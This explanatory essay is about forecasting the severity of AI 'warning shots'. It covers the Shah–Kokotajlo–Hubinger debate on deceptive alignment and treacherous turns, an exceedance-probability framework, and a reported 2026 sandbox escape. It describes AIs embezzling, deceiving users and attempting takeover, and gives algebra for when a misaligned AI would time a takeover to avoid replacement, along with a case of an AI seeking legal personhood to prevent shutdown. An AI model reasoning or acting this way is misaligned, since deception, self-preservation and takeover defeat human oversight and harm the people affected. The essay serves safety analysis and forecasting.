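# Putting Probabilities on the Severity of Future AI Warning Shots

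## What a warning shot is and how its severity can be given a probability

In AI safety, a warning shot is a non-catastrophic AI failure that gives people reason to take a larger danger seriously. Forecasts of warning shots matter for policy because a government may delay costly rules if it expects a conspicuous but survivable accident to come first. If it expects no such accident, it has to act on arguments alone.

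Forecasts of AI warning shots are hard to compare because people use the term for very different events. Suppose one forecaster gives a 95% chance of a warning shot in the next ten years, thinking of an AI bookkeeper that embezzles money from its firm. Another gives 5%, thinking of an AI system that tries to take over the world and fails. They might well agree on the probability of each event and differ only in which one they call a warning shot.

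Philosophers call this a verbal dispute. In the best-known example, from William James, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and onlookers argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, proposes barring the disputed word and seeing whether the two sides still disagree. If the word has rival definitions, the parties give each one a numbered label and argue about the labels one at a time. Chalmers also allows for partly verbal disputes, in which a real disagreement remains after the word is cleared up. Most arguments about AI warning shots seem to be of this kind.

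### Four definitions

In March 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo posted a question to the AI Alignment Forum, *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, in which he defined a warning shot by its effect on opinion. The event had to make a substantial share of the relevant people, such as governments and AI researchers, much more worried about existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). By "substantial" he meant that it must change the minds of more than half of the relevant people who were skeptical or dismissive at the time. His example was an AI about as smart as a very smart politician that escapes and tries to take over the world but only manages to take over North Korea.

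Kokotajlo doubted that anything like this would happen. He thought a weak AI could not do enough damage to scare people, a strong one would succeed in taking over, and the range of ability between them was very narrow. An AI within that range would probably know it was likely to fail and wait. He gave about a 5% chance that an AI would attempt a takeover anyway, despite the poor odds, and fail partway.

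Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend), replied that requiring an event to convince half of all skeptics set a high bar. COVID-19 would probably not meet it as a warning about worse pandemics, and by that definition there might never again be a warning shot for any existential risk. With a more normal bar, he expected plenty of them. AI employees would embezzle funds and AI assistants would threaten their users, then cover it up, and most people would see that there was a serious problem even if no AI came close to taking over a country. Kokotajlo answered that the height of the bar was probably the crux of their disagreement. He agreed that smaller failures would be much better candidates if an event had to convince only 10% of skeptics, and conceded that his definition was unfair in looking for one event, since a series of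 minor ones could convince the same people.

In a later discussion, Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, defined a warning shot for some problem X as a situation in which a deployed model causes obvious, real-world harm because of X. If the problem is deception, a deployed model that acts against its users' wishes and tries to evade detection meets his definition, but a model that testers catch deceiving them in the laboratory does not. He compared the difference to the one between studying reactor meltdowns in a lab and having Chernobyl as an example.

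Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, disagreed in that discussion and counted laboratory findings as warning shots. He cared mainly about whether an event could create a consensus among experts, and he thought a failure caught during training could do that. One of his examples was a boat-racing game in which an AI circled endlessly, collecting power-ups, instead of finishing the race. It hurt nobody, and people who trained such systems already knew that a badly chosen reward produces odd behavior, but the example was still influential. Kokotajlo had assumed that, for an event to qualify, someone would have to die or millions of dollars would have to go missing. Hubinger suggested "canary" or "wake-up call" for what Shah meant, and Shah was willing to just call it evidence.

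A recent case shows how much these definitions differ. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models in a test of their hacking ability had escaped an isolated environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, called it a warning shot, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). Other experts saw it as part of the trial and error of building such capabilities, and no cause for panic. Hubinger's definition is hard to apply here, because the models were still in testing but the servers they broke into were real. Kokotajlo's depends on whether most skeptics changed their minds, which nobody could have known that week. The case probably meets Shah's definition, if only as evidence that experts could come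 to agree on.

### Harm done and response provoked

These definitions mix up the harm an event does, in deaths, money or damaged systems, with the response it provokes, in changed opinions or new rules. Hubinger's definition uses harm. Kokotajlo's uses response alone, so strictly speaking a sufficiently persuasive book would qualify, even if no AI had failed. Christiano describes kinds of misconduct but still judges them by whether people come to see a problem. Shah's standard is also about response, but the event only has to be capable of producing agreement among experts.

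Later writers have separated the two or combined them in other ways. The EA Forum wiki entry *Warning shot* requires both, defining the term as a global catastrophe that lowers existential risk by making people more concerned about future catastrophes. The entry uses "warning sign" for anything that raises concern, catastrophe or not, and "fire alarm" for a warning sign that makes the danger common knowledge. People use the three terms interchangeably, according to the entry. Guest (2023), in *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)*, puts the most emphasis on response, defining a risk awareness moment as the point after which concern about extreme risks from AI is so high that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. The concept is deliberately neutral about the cause, which might be an AI failure or a new book.

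A more harmful event does not necessarily get a larger response. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* puts the extra deaths from COVID-19 at between 15 and 35 million, yet societies have done surprisingly little since then to prevent the next pandemic. The boat in the racing game did no damage, but it became a stock example in talks on AI safety.

Harm is the more convenient measure for forecasting. A response depends on who the audience is and what it believed beforehand. Kokotajlo's bar also rises over time, because once the easily persuaded have changed their minds, the remaining skeptics are harder to win over, and an equally alarming second event may not count. It is also circular to ask whether a warning shot would lead to regulation if events only count once they have changed people's minds. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* avoids this by treating whether an event will occur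 and whether it will lead to effective action as separate questions.

Still, a scale based only on harm leaves out what the AI was trying to do. Suppose an AI system makes a serious attempt to take over the world, and its developer stops it within an hour, before it harms anyone. The attempt would rank at the bottom of such a scale, though Kokotajlo would have put it at or near the top. A scale that covers both intent and harm has to record what the AI was trying to do as well as the harm it caused, and whoever builds the scale has to decide how to combine the two.

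### Credences and counting rules

A credence is a person's degree of belief that something is or will be true, given as a probability. A credence about hurricanes can be based on a long record of past storms. Nobody has a record of failed AI takeovers, so a credence about one rests on judgment, and two careful people can look at the same evidence and give different probabilities. The arithmetic that follows applies to both kinds of credence, but it can't make one based on judgment any better founded.

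A credence also needs a counting rule, meaning written criteria for which events count. A usable rule specifies the harm threshold, the causal role AI must have played, the period, and who judges. Here is an invented example: before the end of 2031, will an AI system, acting against the intentions of both its developer and its user, cause at least $100 million of damage in a single event, as judged by a named panel? Without the words about intentions, the question would cover not only misalignment (an AI pursuing what its developers and users did not intend) but also misuse (a person using AI to do harm), so a criminal gang that used AI to steal $100 million from a bank would count. That change alone could reasonably move a forecaster from 20% to 80%.

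The causal clause is the hardest to apply. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* points out that the origins of COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza remain unresolved, and that a pathogen designed with AI's help might show no sign of it. A panel could then agree on the number of deaths but be unable to determine whether the event counts. The rule has to cover such cases in advance, for instance by requiring that AI involvement be more likely than not.

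The wording of a forecasting question deserves care, even though verbal disputes are usually a distraction. Chalmers makes an exception for contracts and laws, where what a word covers has practical consequences. A forecasting question is like a contract in this respect, because the forecasters' scores or payouts depend on how it is worded.

### Probabilities on a scale of levels

Insurers have long had to state the chance of losses of different sizes, and their main tool applies directly to warning shots. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021) defines the exceedance probability of a loss x, EP(x) = P(X > x), as the chance that losses will exceed x within a set future period. On a severity scale, an ordered list of levels from minor to major, the corresponding quantity is the probability of at least one event at or above a given level within the period.

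In this example, a forecaster considers the next five years using a three-level scale defined by the damage from a single event. The numbers are invented.

| Level | Damage from one event | Chance of at least one event at this level or above | Chance that this is the highest level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Under $1 million | (not applicable) | 10% |
| 1 | $1 million or more | 90% | 40% |
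| 2 | $100 million or more | 50% | 40% |
| 3 | $10 billion or more | 10% | 10% |

The values in the third column can never increase with severity. A $10 billion event is also an event of at least $100 million, so an event of at least $100 million must be at least as probable as a $10 billion one. A forecaster who gives 10% to "level 2 or above" and 15% to "level 3" has made a logical mistake.

The last column is the highest-level distribution, which gives the probability that each level is the most severe one reached in the period. It comes from subtracting adjacent exceedance probabilities. There is a 50% chance of an event at level 2 or above and a 10% chance of one at level 3, so the chance that the worst event is at level 2 is 40%. The chance of no event at any level is 100% minus 90%, or 10%. If E₁, E₂ and E₃ are the exceedance probabilities, the highest-level distribution is 1 − E₁,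 E₁ − E₂, E₂ − E₃ and E₃, which always sums to 1. Adding these probabilities from the most severe level down recovers the exceedance probabilities, so the two columns hold the same information.

The two are easy to confuse. "40% for level 2" sounds like an exceedance probability, and a listener who takes it for one will think the forecaster is ten percentage points more optimistic than they are. A third possible reading is the chance of at least one event that falls exactly in level 2, whether or not something worse also happens. Here that chance is between 40% and 50%, depending on how often a level-3 disaster comes with a level-2 one. Probabilities of this third kind can rise with severity. If a question doesn't specify which reading is meant, the answers will be a mixture of all three.

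*Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* gives an example in which the annual chance of a category 5 hurricane is 0.3% and of a category 4 hurricane 0.6%, which makes 0.9% for category 4 or worse. For category 1 or worse, it reports 8.7%, whereas adding the probabilities for each category would give 9.0%. The totals differ because the calculation multiplies the chances of avoiding each category, as if the categories were independent, even though the example assumes at most one hurricane a year. The difference hardly matters for hurricanes, but it can matter for AI, where the probabilities are often large. For example, someone who gives 70% to a level-1 event and 50% to a level-2 event cannot add them to get 120%. It is safer to ask forecasters for exceedance probabilities directly than to calculate them from separate answers.

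The highest-level distribution is similar to what catastrophe modelers call the occurrence exceedance curve, which *Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results* (2017) explains as a description of the largest event in a year. A separate aggregate curve describes the year's total losses, and the two can rank years differently. In ten simulated years from *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling*, year 3 has a bigger worst loss than year 9 (1,713 against 1,644) but a smaller total (4,590 against 5,400). The highest-level distribution also leaves out the number of events, so a decade with one embezzling AI counts the same as a decade with five hundred. This omission could matter, because Kokotajlo conceded to Christiano that a long run of minor failures might persuade skeptics as well as a single large one.

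### From a probability to an expected number of events

Someone who wants to know about the five hundred needs an expected number of events, and under one assumption it follows from the probability of at least one. The US Geological Survey sets out the conversion for earthquakes in USGS's *What is earthquake hazard?*. If events occur independently of one another (the Poisson assumption), and n is the number to expect over the period, then the chance of seeing none is e⁻ⁿ. The chance p of at least one is therefore 1 − e⁻ⁿ, and turning this around gives

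n = −ln(1 − p).

A 5% chance of at least one event in 50 years corresponds to 0.051 expected events. A flood that comes once a century on average has 0.5 expected occurrences in 50 years, which gives a 39% chance of at least one.

For the forecaster in the table, the 50% chance of an event at level 2 or above converts to −ln(0.5), or 0.69 expected events in five years, which is about 0.14 a year. The 90% for level 1 or above converts to 2.3 events, and the 10% for level 3 converts to 0.105. The 90% probability is nine times the 10% probability, but the expected number of events is about 22 times as large. The effect is stronger near the top of the range, where an increase of only four percentage points, from 95% to 99%, raises the expected number from 3.0 to 4.6.

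The conversion also helps compare two people's answers for different periods. If the rate is steady, 50% in five years means about 13% in any one year and 75% in ten. Dividing 50% by five would give 10% a year, which is too low, and doubling it would wrongly imply that the event is certain within ten years.

Independence is a strong assumption even for earthquakes. It means the forecast ignores how long ago the last event was, and USGS's *Time-Dependent Earthquake Probability Maps* contrasts it with models in which the date of the last earthquake matters. The assumption is even less plausible for AI failures. Hubinger expects companies to deploy many copies of nearly the same system. If they do, one flaw could cause failures in many places at once. A forecaster might then assign a 50% chance to no events and a 50% chance to twenty. The probability of at least one event is still 50%, but the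 expected number is 10, rather than the 0.69 that independence implies. If the first failure instead leads developers to fix the cause permanently, there is never a second, and the expected number is 0.5.

Dividing by years also assumes a steady rate, but AI systems change a lot in five years. A forecaster who says 50% may mean that there is a 50% chance the problem is real and will almost certainly cause a failure within five years, and a 50% chance that researchers have solved it or it never existed. The ten-year probability would then still be about 50%, not the 75% that the formula gives.

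## The Shah–Kokotajlo exchange and its five levels of severity

Hubinger set out his expectation that companies will deploy many copies of nearly the same AI system in a December 2020 post, *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*. He argued that if such systems were deceiving their developers, they would probably give no warning before they turned on people. Shah disagreed in the comments, and Kokotajlo defended part of Hubinger's case. After many rounds, Kokotajlo suggested that they write down probabilities for failures of different severity. Shah did so for five levels, giving examples of all but the most severe.

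### Why similar AI systems might give no warning

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Hubinger calls a takeoff homogeneous if the AI systems deployed during it are similar, especially in how well aligned they are. His reasons for expecting this are mostly economic. Training an advanced system costs far more than running it, so whoever trains the first one can afford to run many copies, and most other organizations will find it cheaper to license a copy than to train a rival. Some will train their own anyway, such as a government that doesn't want to depend on a foreign supplier, but they will probably copy the method that worked because a failed training run is expensive. Developers will also use each generation of AI to help build the next, which tends to pass on its alignment or misalignment. More reckless developers will eventually appear,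 but Hubinger expected their systems to be too far behind by then to pose an existential risk.

None of this requires fast progress or a single dominant company. He thought it quite plausible that AI would develop slowly and gradually in many organizations at once, with all of them using basically the same thing.

Hubinger therefore concluded that a warning shot was unlikely for deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training because doing so helps it pursue some other goal later. If developers miss the deception and deploy the system widely, copies that share a goal can wait for the best moment and then all defect together, in a way that people can't recover from. They are under much less pressure to act early than a lone deceptive AI in a mixed population, which might have to act before it was ready because a rival could move first or its developers could replace it with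 a system that had different goals.

Shah asked what exactly would be homogeneous. He expected AI systems to share algorithms but differ in their fine-tuning, the training that adapts a general model to a task, and he thought alignment would depend a lot on fine-tuning. Hubinger replied that once a model is general enough to do all the tasks, fine-tuning mostly determines which one it does and doesn't change its underlying goals. Shah asked whether that was already true of GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that developers were then adapting to many uses. Hubinger thought it would become true when models became fairly coherent optimizers with their own objectives, though he was pretty uncertain. Shah still expected AI systems to end up about equally aligned, but he thought this would be because people put in the effort to align them.

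Another commenter said that if Hubinger was wrong about this and developers trained many specialized models by different methods, any one of them might fail visibly, which ought to make people suspicious of the others. The models would also understand each other poorly and have trouble coordinating.

### Does the absence of warnings require a discontinuity?

Shah's main objection was that Hubinger had implicitly assumed a discontinuity, an abrupt jump in capability. In Hubinger's story, AI systems as a group go directly from barely being able to deceive anyone to being able to coordinate a takeover. Shah thought that the usual arguments against abrupt jumps in a single AI system applied equally well to the whole population. He agreed that a discontinuity would mean fewer warning shots, but not that similarity between systems would cause a discontinuity.

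Hubinger answered that he was relying only on the systems' ability to coordinate. Shah then listed five ways in which the world might get a warning shot for deception:

1. An AI so incompetent that it makes little sense to call it aligned or misaligned does something bad, which makes it clear that more capable systems built the same way would deceive people.
2. A misaligned but incompetent AI tries a deceptive plan, and people catch it.
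3. A misaligned and competent AI is about to lose its place to a new system, so it tries a plan that it knows will probably fail.
4. A person demonstrates convincingly that an AI is misaligned.
5. Another AI demonstrates it.

Similarity between AIs would make one less likely to expose another, but Shah thought it had basically no effect on the rest of the list. Much of his probability of a warning shot came from incompetent AIs and human demonstrations.

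Hubinger disputed more of the list. He thought incompetent plotters would be rarer because a coordinated plan would be harder to botch, and that an AI facing replacement would have less reason to gamble if its successor was likely to share its goals. He wouldn't call the bumbling AI or the human demonstration a warning shot for deception, since the bumbling AI isn't really deceptive and the AI exposed in the demonstration has done no harm yet. If a model was too clumsy to hide its deception, its developers would presumably find out during training and not deploy it. Shah counted that kind of discovery as a warning shot, so on this point they disagreed only about what the term means.

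Kokotajlo then offered an argument that doesn't depend on similarity. He distinguished three skills: taking over the world, deceiving people, and knowing whether you can currently take over. Suppose all three improve gradually, but the last two develop first. By the time an AI could make a serious attempt at takeover, it would already know whether the attempt would work, and it would keep quiet until it could succeed. The first attempt would therefore succeed, even though no skill had improved suddenly.

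The logic seems right, but it doesn't cover AI systems that are still bad at lying or at judging their own strength. Imagine that AI systems become good liars in year 3, good judges of their own strength in year 5, and capable of takeover in year 10. From year 5 onward, an AI that wants to take over knows that it should wait. But in year 2, an AI with aims its developers don't share would lie badly, and people might well catch it. In year 4, it would lie well but might misjudge its strength and try something hopeless. The argument rules out these early failures only if AI systems have no such aims until they can judge their strength well, or if nobody deploys them before then.

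It also depends on the order in which the skills appear, which people were debating well before this thread. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own values once nobody can stop it. According to LessWrong's entry *Treacherous Turn*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected in 2016 that an AI with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them, since a web of lies quickly gets complicated. A post that Stuart Armstrong co-wrote turns this objection into a prediction, called the "sordid stumble", that an AI with undesirable values will reveal them before it can hide them. This reverses Kokotajlo's order. Shah leaned the same way as Goertzel in an interview with AI Impacts. When Asya Bergal asked whether people might fail to recognize what was wrong with a system and then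 deploy a bigger one that was deceptive, Shah thought it would be strange if nobody noticed an AI deliberately hiding information.

*Preparing for a warning shot* gives another reason to doubt that the skills will arrive in a convenient order. AI systems are extremely competent in some areas and very weak in others, so a system might overestimate its abilities or misunderstand an important constraint. It also notes that a model might act early because it expects its values to change before it could take over.

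A little algebra helps with that last possibility. Let q be an AI's chance of succeeding if it tries to take over now, q′ its chance if it waits a year, and h the chance that its developers replace or retrain it in the meantime. If it cares only about succeeding eventually, and gets nothing from a failed attempt, it does better to wait when

(1 − h)q′ > q.

An AI with a 1% chance of succeeding now and a 40% chance next year should wait unless its chance of being replaced is above 97.5%. If waiting would only raise its chance of success from 1% to 1.5%, a 34% chance of replacement is enough to make it act now, even though the attempt would fail 99 times out of 100. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that rapid progress encourages patience and slow progress encourages failed attempts. *Preparing for a warning shot* lists a slow takeoff among its reasons to expect them. Hubinger's point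 about successors is also relevant, because an AI loses nothing by being replaced if its replacement would have the same goals. In that case h is effectively zero, and the AI should wait as long as its chances are improving.

Similarity between AI systems also affects the chance that at least one makes an error of judgment. Suppose each system has a 1% chance of badly overestimating its strength and trying too early. Among 100 systems whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If the 100 are copies that reason identically from the same evidence, the chance stays at 1%. So similarity probably does make it less likely that an incompetent plotter reveals the danger, as Hubinger said, though the chance for real copies would fall somewhere in between because they would see different evidence.

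Even an AI with perfect judgment might act before it is certain of success. If it acts once its chance of success reaches 90%, its first attempt has a 10% chance of failing. Kokotajlo's argument shows that a failed takeover might never happen, even if progress is gradual. It doesn't rule one out, and Kokotajlo himself gave one a probability above zero.

### Mutineers and embezzlers

Shah was thinking of incidents less serious than failed takeovers. He asked why AI systems wouldn't deceive people about smaller things, and gave the example of an AI that tricks a chief executive into handing over all of the company's money and then spends it on something else.

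Kokotajlo replied that the executive would try to get the money back, undo whatever the AI had done with it, or at least shut the AI down, so an AI with larger ambitions would expect this and leave the money alone. As exceptions, he suggested that the AI might use the money to lobby for legal personhood, so that the executive could no longer switch it off, or to build a copy of itself in North Korea. It might also have a short-term goal that it could achieve before anyone noticed. He found cases like these somewhat plausible, while Shah thought they should be the default expectation unless there was a discontinuity.

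Shah argued for this by analogy with people. Kokotajlo's reasoning would imply that no human would ever deceive another until they could take over the world, which is obviously false. Kokotajlo replied that humans are in a situation like a slow takeoff with many different AIs spread across many owners. He would also expect small deceptions in a world like that, but he put most of his probability on other kinds of world. Shah didn't accept the contrast, because he thought humans were more alike than AI systems would be. Evolution went through the difficult process of creating humans once and has since made copies with tiny changes, and people grow up in fairly similar surroundings. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and GPT-3 were trained in completely different environments.

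Shah seems right that people are very similar, but this may not be the kind of similarity that matters. People mostly want things for themselves, so two people with nearly identical brains can still compete for the same job. Copies of an AI might all want the same outcome, and then none of them would gain by acting too early. Shah himself noted earlier in the thread that even identical systems can come into conflict if each one's preferences are about itself. The human analogy is a good guide to AI systems with such preferences, but not to copies that all want the same outcome.

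Kokotajlo used the analogy of a captain who suspects that the crew might mutiny. The captain probably won't get a warning shot, because mutinous sailors are smart enough to keep quiet until morale is low enough, the captain is disliked enough, and enough of the crew know that the others feel the same way. These conditions can all develop gradually without the captain seeing anything until it is too late.

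The analogy works well for takeovers. Some mutinies fail because a sailor informs on the rest or because the leaders misjudge their support, and both have counterparts in the thread. One AI may expose another, which is less likely if the AIs all have the same goals, or an AI may be bad at assessing its own strength. But the analogy is of little help with petty theft, since sailors who would never risk a premature mutiny may still steal from the stores.

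Shah conceded that an AI might take over the world by releasing an engineered pandemic, staging simultaneous coups in the major governments, or using a robotic army, without any earlier AI having tried and failed. But he didn't think this was particularly relevant to predicting the future. Kokotajlo conceded that if warning shots included minor events like the boat race, he was fairly confident that only a discontinuity could explain their complete absence. He also said he might accept the weaker claim that an absence of warning shots would *probably* be due to a discontinuity.

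By this point Shah and Kokotajlo agreed about most of the individual cases. Kokotajlo suspected that their main disagreement was about how people would respond to small failures. He called a failed takeover a "strong" warning shot and anything less a "weak" one, and he expected weak ones to make institutions only moderately more careful. Shah thought weak ones could greatly increase caution, provided people weren't already being very careful, but that a failed takeover would increase it even more.

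### Shah's scale

Hubinger then gave the definition based on obvious harm from a deployed model, and added that by default he expected no warning shot for deception. Kokotajlo asked whether Shah would at least call that position plausible without a discontinuity. He also worried that they had been talking past each other, and suggested skipping the question. Instead, they could arrange possible failures on a spectrum of severity, illustrate it with some cases, and assign probabilities across it. He thought their distributions might be quite similar, especially if both assumed a slow takeoff.

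Shah said he didn't find the position plausible on those terms, and then filled in the spectrum. The table gives his levels, his anchor cases (examples showing what each level means) and his credences.

| Level | Anchor cases | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, with little increase in caution | An AI exploits a badly chosen reward. A robot hand moves in front of a ball so that it looks as if it is grasping it. GPT-3 answers nonsense questions with a straight face, although a better prompt shows that it can tell they are nonsense. | Already happened |
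| Minor, with some damage, mostly bad publicity or lost trust | An assistant falsely says that it can't use a scheduling website, because it prefers to arrange meetings by email. A cleaning robot sweeps dust under the rug, knowing that its user would disapprove. | 95% |
| Moderate, comparable to things the law punishes | An AI in charge of a company embezzles money. An AI knowingly runs a Ponzi scheme that its designers wouldn't endorse. An AI helps minors find online shops for drugs and alcohol. | 90% |
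| Major, with lots of damage and huge news coverage | An AI blows up an "enemy building" and hides the plan from everyone, because it knows they would try to stop it. An AI captures a rival company's employees and tortures them for trade secrets. | 60% |
| Strong, a failed attempt to take over the world | No specific case | 20% |

Shah admitted that his examples of major failures felt somewhat implausible. He attributed this mostly to not knowing the best ways to achieve a goal when you have no moral scruples. The thread had long gaps, and he probably wrote this in 2021, years before AI models broke into Hugging Face's servers.

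The biggest drop, from 60% to 20%, is between a major failure and a failed takeover, and Shah gave the least justification for the lower number. A failed takeover seemed unlikely to him, but he couldn't rule it out, and he avoided an extreme value because the future is hard to predict. The 20% therefore reflects his uncertainty more than an estimate built up from scenarios. He deliberately excluded cases where several AI systems try to take over and other AI systems stop them, because humans would already have lost meaningful control and he didn't think a warning would help them by then.

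The levels don't all measure the same thing. The lowest is defined partly by people's response, in that nobody becomes much more careful. The second is about damage to reputation, the third uses a legal standard, the fourth combines damage with publicity, and the highest is about what the AI was trying to do. This makes some events hard to place. For example, an AI that carelessly loses a hospital's records might do more damage than an embezzler without doing anything like a crime.

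The easiest example in a level also determines how demanding that level is. Running a Ponzi scheme takes planning and sustained deception, but an AI could help a teenager buy alcohol simply because its safeguards failed. If that is enough for a moderate warning shot, a probability of 90% is not very surprising, and someone who doubts that AIs will ever run frauds could still accept it. The thread had been arguing about deception, which the alcohol example doesn't involve. Determining whether Shah and Hubinger really disagreed would require a separate credence for the embezzlement.

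### The conditions behind the percentages

Shah thought there was some chance that researchers would solve the problem before any warning shots, or that there had never been a problem. Either possibility would lower his percentages for reasons unrelated to his disagreement with Kokotajlo. Two people could both say 40%, one because he trusts alignment researchers and the other because he expects AIs to be sneaky, and still disagree widely.

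Shah rejected an obvious way to remove this effect, which is to consider only worlds where an existential catastrophe occurs, since the problem clearly went unsolved in those. His reason was that catastrophe is more likely without a warning shot, so this restriction would also select for worlds without one.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a warning shot at 60%, and the chance of catastrophe at 10% with a warning shot and 30% without one. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30%, or 18%. Only 6 of those 18 percentage points come from worlds with a warning shot, so the same forecaster should lower the chance of a warning shot from 60% to 33% when asked to assume that a catastrophe happens.

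Instead, Shah conditioned his estimates in a way he called a weird operation. For each level, he imagined the time when AI systems capable of deliberately causing that much damage are doing a significant amount of work, and he assumed that nobody had solved the problem in practice by then. The 90% for moderate failures thus means roughly that if AI systems capable of embezzlement are doing a lot of the world's work and the problem is still unsolved, there is a 90% chance of a failure on the scale of embezzlement. He also assumed no discontinuity, since that was the situation in which he and Kokotajlo seemed to disagree.

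The condition was a good choice for their argument because it removes the chance that the problem gets solved and most of the disagreement about abrupt jumps, leaving the question of whether misaligned AIs would show themselves. But it makes the numbers less useful to anyone else. To estimate how likely a major AI failure is, a government would have to multiply Shah's 60% by the chance that the condition holds, then add the chance that it doesn't hold and such a failure still happens, but Shah gave neither figure.

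### Subtracting one level from the next

If these credences were exceedance probabilities, we could subtract each from the one below it on the scale, as in the earlier example with levels of damage. The lowest level has already happened, so it counts as 100%. The result would be a 5% chance that things never get worse than the lowest level, 5% that the worst is a minor failure with some damage, 30% a moderate failure, 40% a major one and 20% a failed takeover. The most likely worst case would then be a major failure.

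Subtracting Shah's probabilities this way isn't strictly valid, because they have different conditions. His 90% is conditional on the problem being unsolved when AIs capable of embezzlement are doing a lot of work, while his 60% is conditional on it still being unsolved when AIs capable of bombing buildings are doing a lot of work, which is presumably later. The subtraction leaves out the possibility that researchers solve the problem in between.

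The next table shows how much this could matter. The chances that the problem is still unsolved are invented. For simplicity, the table assumes no discontinuity, and no failures at a given level if the problem is solved in time.

| Level | Shah's credence | Direct subtraction | Invented chance that the problem is still unsolved | Credence × that chance | Subtraction after this correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
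| Minor, little added caution | Already happened | 5% | (not applicable) | 100% | 24% |
| Minor, some damage | 95% | 5% | 80% | 76% | 22% |
| Moderate | 90% | 30% | 60% | 54% | 30% |
| Major | 60% | 40% | 40% | 24% | 18% |
| Failed takeover | 20% | 20% | 30% | 6% | 6% |

With these numbers, the most likely worst case is a moderate failure, and the chance that the worst is a major failure or a failed takeover drops from 60% to 24%. The numbers are invented, but any reasonable set would shift probability toward the milder levels.

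Shah gave a credence for each type of warning shot but didn't say whether "major" meant "major or worse". The difference matters if a failed takeover can do little damage. A takeover attempt that the AI's developer stops within an hour would be at the top of his scale without being a major failure, the level below. His credences fall as severity rises, as they must if each one covers that level or worse, but this doesn't prove he meant them that way.

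Finally, the scale has no calendar dates. The time when capable systems do a significant amount of work might be 2027 for one level and 2040 for another, and people could argue about whether it had arrived. Without dates, nobody can convert Shah's 60% into a chance per year or an expected number of events by a given date. Nobody can score it either, because a decade without a major failure could always mean that the time hadn't come yet.

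### Earlier numbers from Kokotajlo and Christiano

Kokotajlo had proposed the comparison, but as of August 2026 the comments on *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* contained no credence distribution from him. He did say in the thread that there would probably be various weak warning shots, which implies a probability of more than 50% for at least one failure less severe than a takeover attempt. He did not indicate how he would have divided that probability between embezzlement and bombings.

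Kokotajlo gave an earlier estimate for the top of the scale in the discussion under his question of March 26, 2020. He put a 5% probability on a fairly specific scenario in which an AI with little to gain from waiting attempts a takeover, knowing it has only about a 1% chance of success, and fails.

Shah's 20% and Kokotajlo's 5% are answers to different questions, so they don't show whether the two disagreed. Shah gave the probability of any failed takeover that leaves humans in control, assuming no discontinuity and an unsolved problem. Kokotajlo gave the probability of a takeover failing in one particular way, without either assumption. If Shah had thought there was a 25% chance that his assumptions would hold, and no chance of a failed takeover otherwise, his unconditional probability would also have been 5%.

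In the same discussion, one commenter suggested that badly designed AIs might also fail by defeating themselves. One might try to take over the world without realizing that people could stop it by unplugging the machine it was running on. Another might violently break through the barriers around its own reward signal, give itself the maximum reward, and then do nothing. Kokotajlo asked for a credence, and the commenter put this whole category at 2% to 10%. Kokotajlo didn't find it that plausible. He gave less than 1% to another participant's examples, one of which was an AI so impatient that it would rather aim a nuclear missile at itself than spend a few hours on a better plan. The total credence for failed takeovers has to combine routes like these, so it should be at least as high as the credence for the most likely one.

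Christiano's number from that discussion is easy to misread in the same way. He gave "maybe 10-20%" to a world in which AI motivations are so unified that all AIs want to take over, and a failed takeover attempt is the only frightening thing people could ever see. That is his credence about what AIs will want, not the probability that they attempt a takeover or that an attempt fails. Kokotajlo replied that he hadn't been imagining such unity.

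Christiano thought it much more likely that people would gradually eliminate the other kinds of failure until only the patient, treacherous ones were left. The value of the earlier warnings would then depend on whether people were willing to generalize from an embezzling AI to one that was biding its time. In the later thread, Kokotajlo named Christiano as someone who took failed takeovers seriously as warning shots, but said he might have misunderstood Christiano's view. In his 2020 comments, Christiano put far more weight on the smaller failures. An estimate higher than his 10–20% would imply fewer embezzling AIs, but failed takeovers could become either more or less likely.

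## Warning-shot questions put to AI skeptics and worried experts in 2023

Shah's credences had no deadline and no written rule for what counted as a warning shot. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 forecasters more precise questions about warning shots, with a deadline of 2030. It chose people who disagreed sharply about whether AI will destroy humanity, so their answers also give some idea of how much a warning shot would change minds on either side.

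In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call their study an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their views. The full report came out in March 2024, and a peer-reviewed version followed in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

### The two groups

The institute had already run a larger tournament in 2022. Its median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while its median superforecaster (a generalist with a top record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments) gave 0.38%. Months of discussion hardly changed either group's estimates. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters hadn't engaged properly with the arguments, so the institute ran another study with fewer people and more support.

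Eleven of the new participants were skeptics: nine superforecasters and two experts in relevant fields. All eleven had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the organizers expected them to give more than 10%. To find them, the organizers started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. On these calls, they summarized each other's views and tried to think of possible cruxes.

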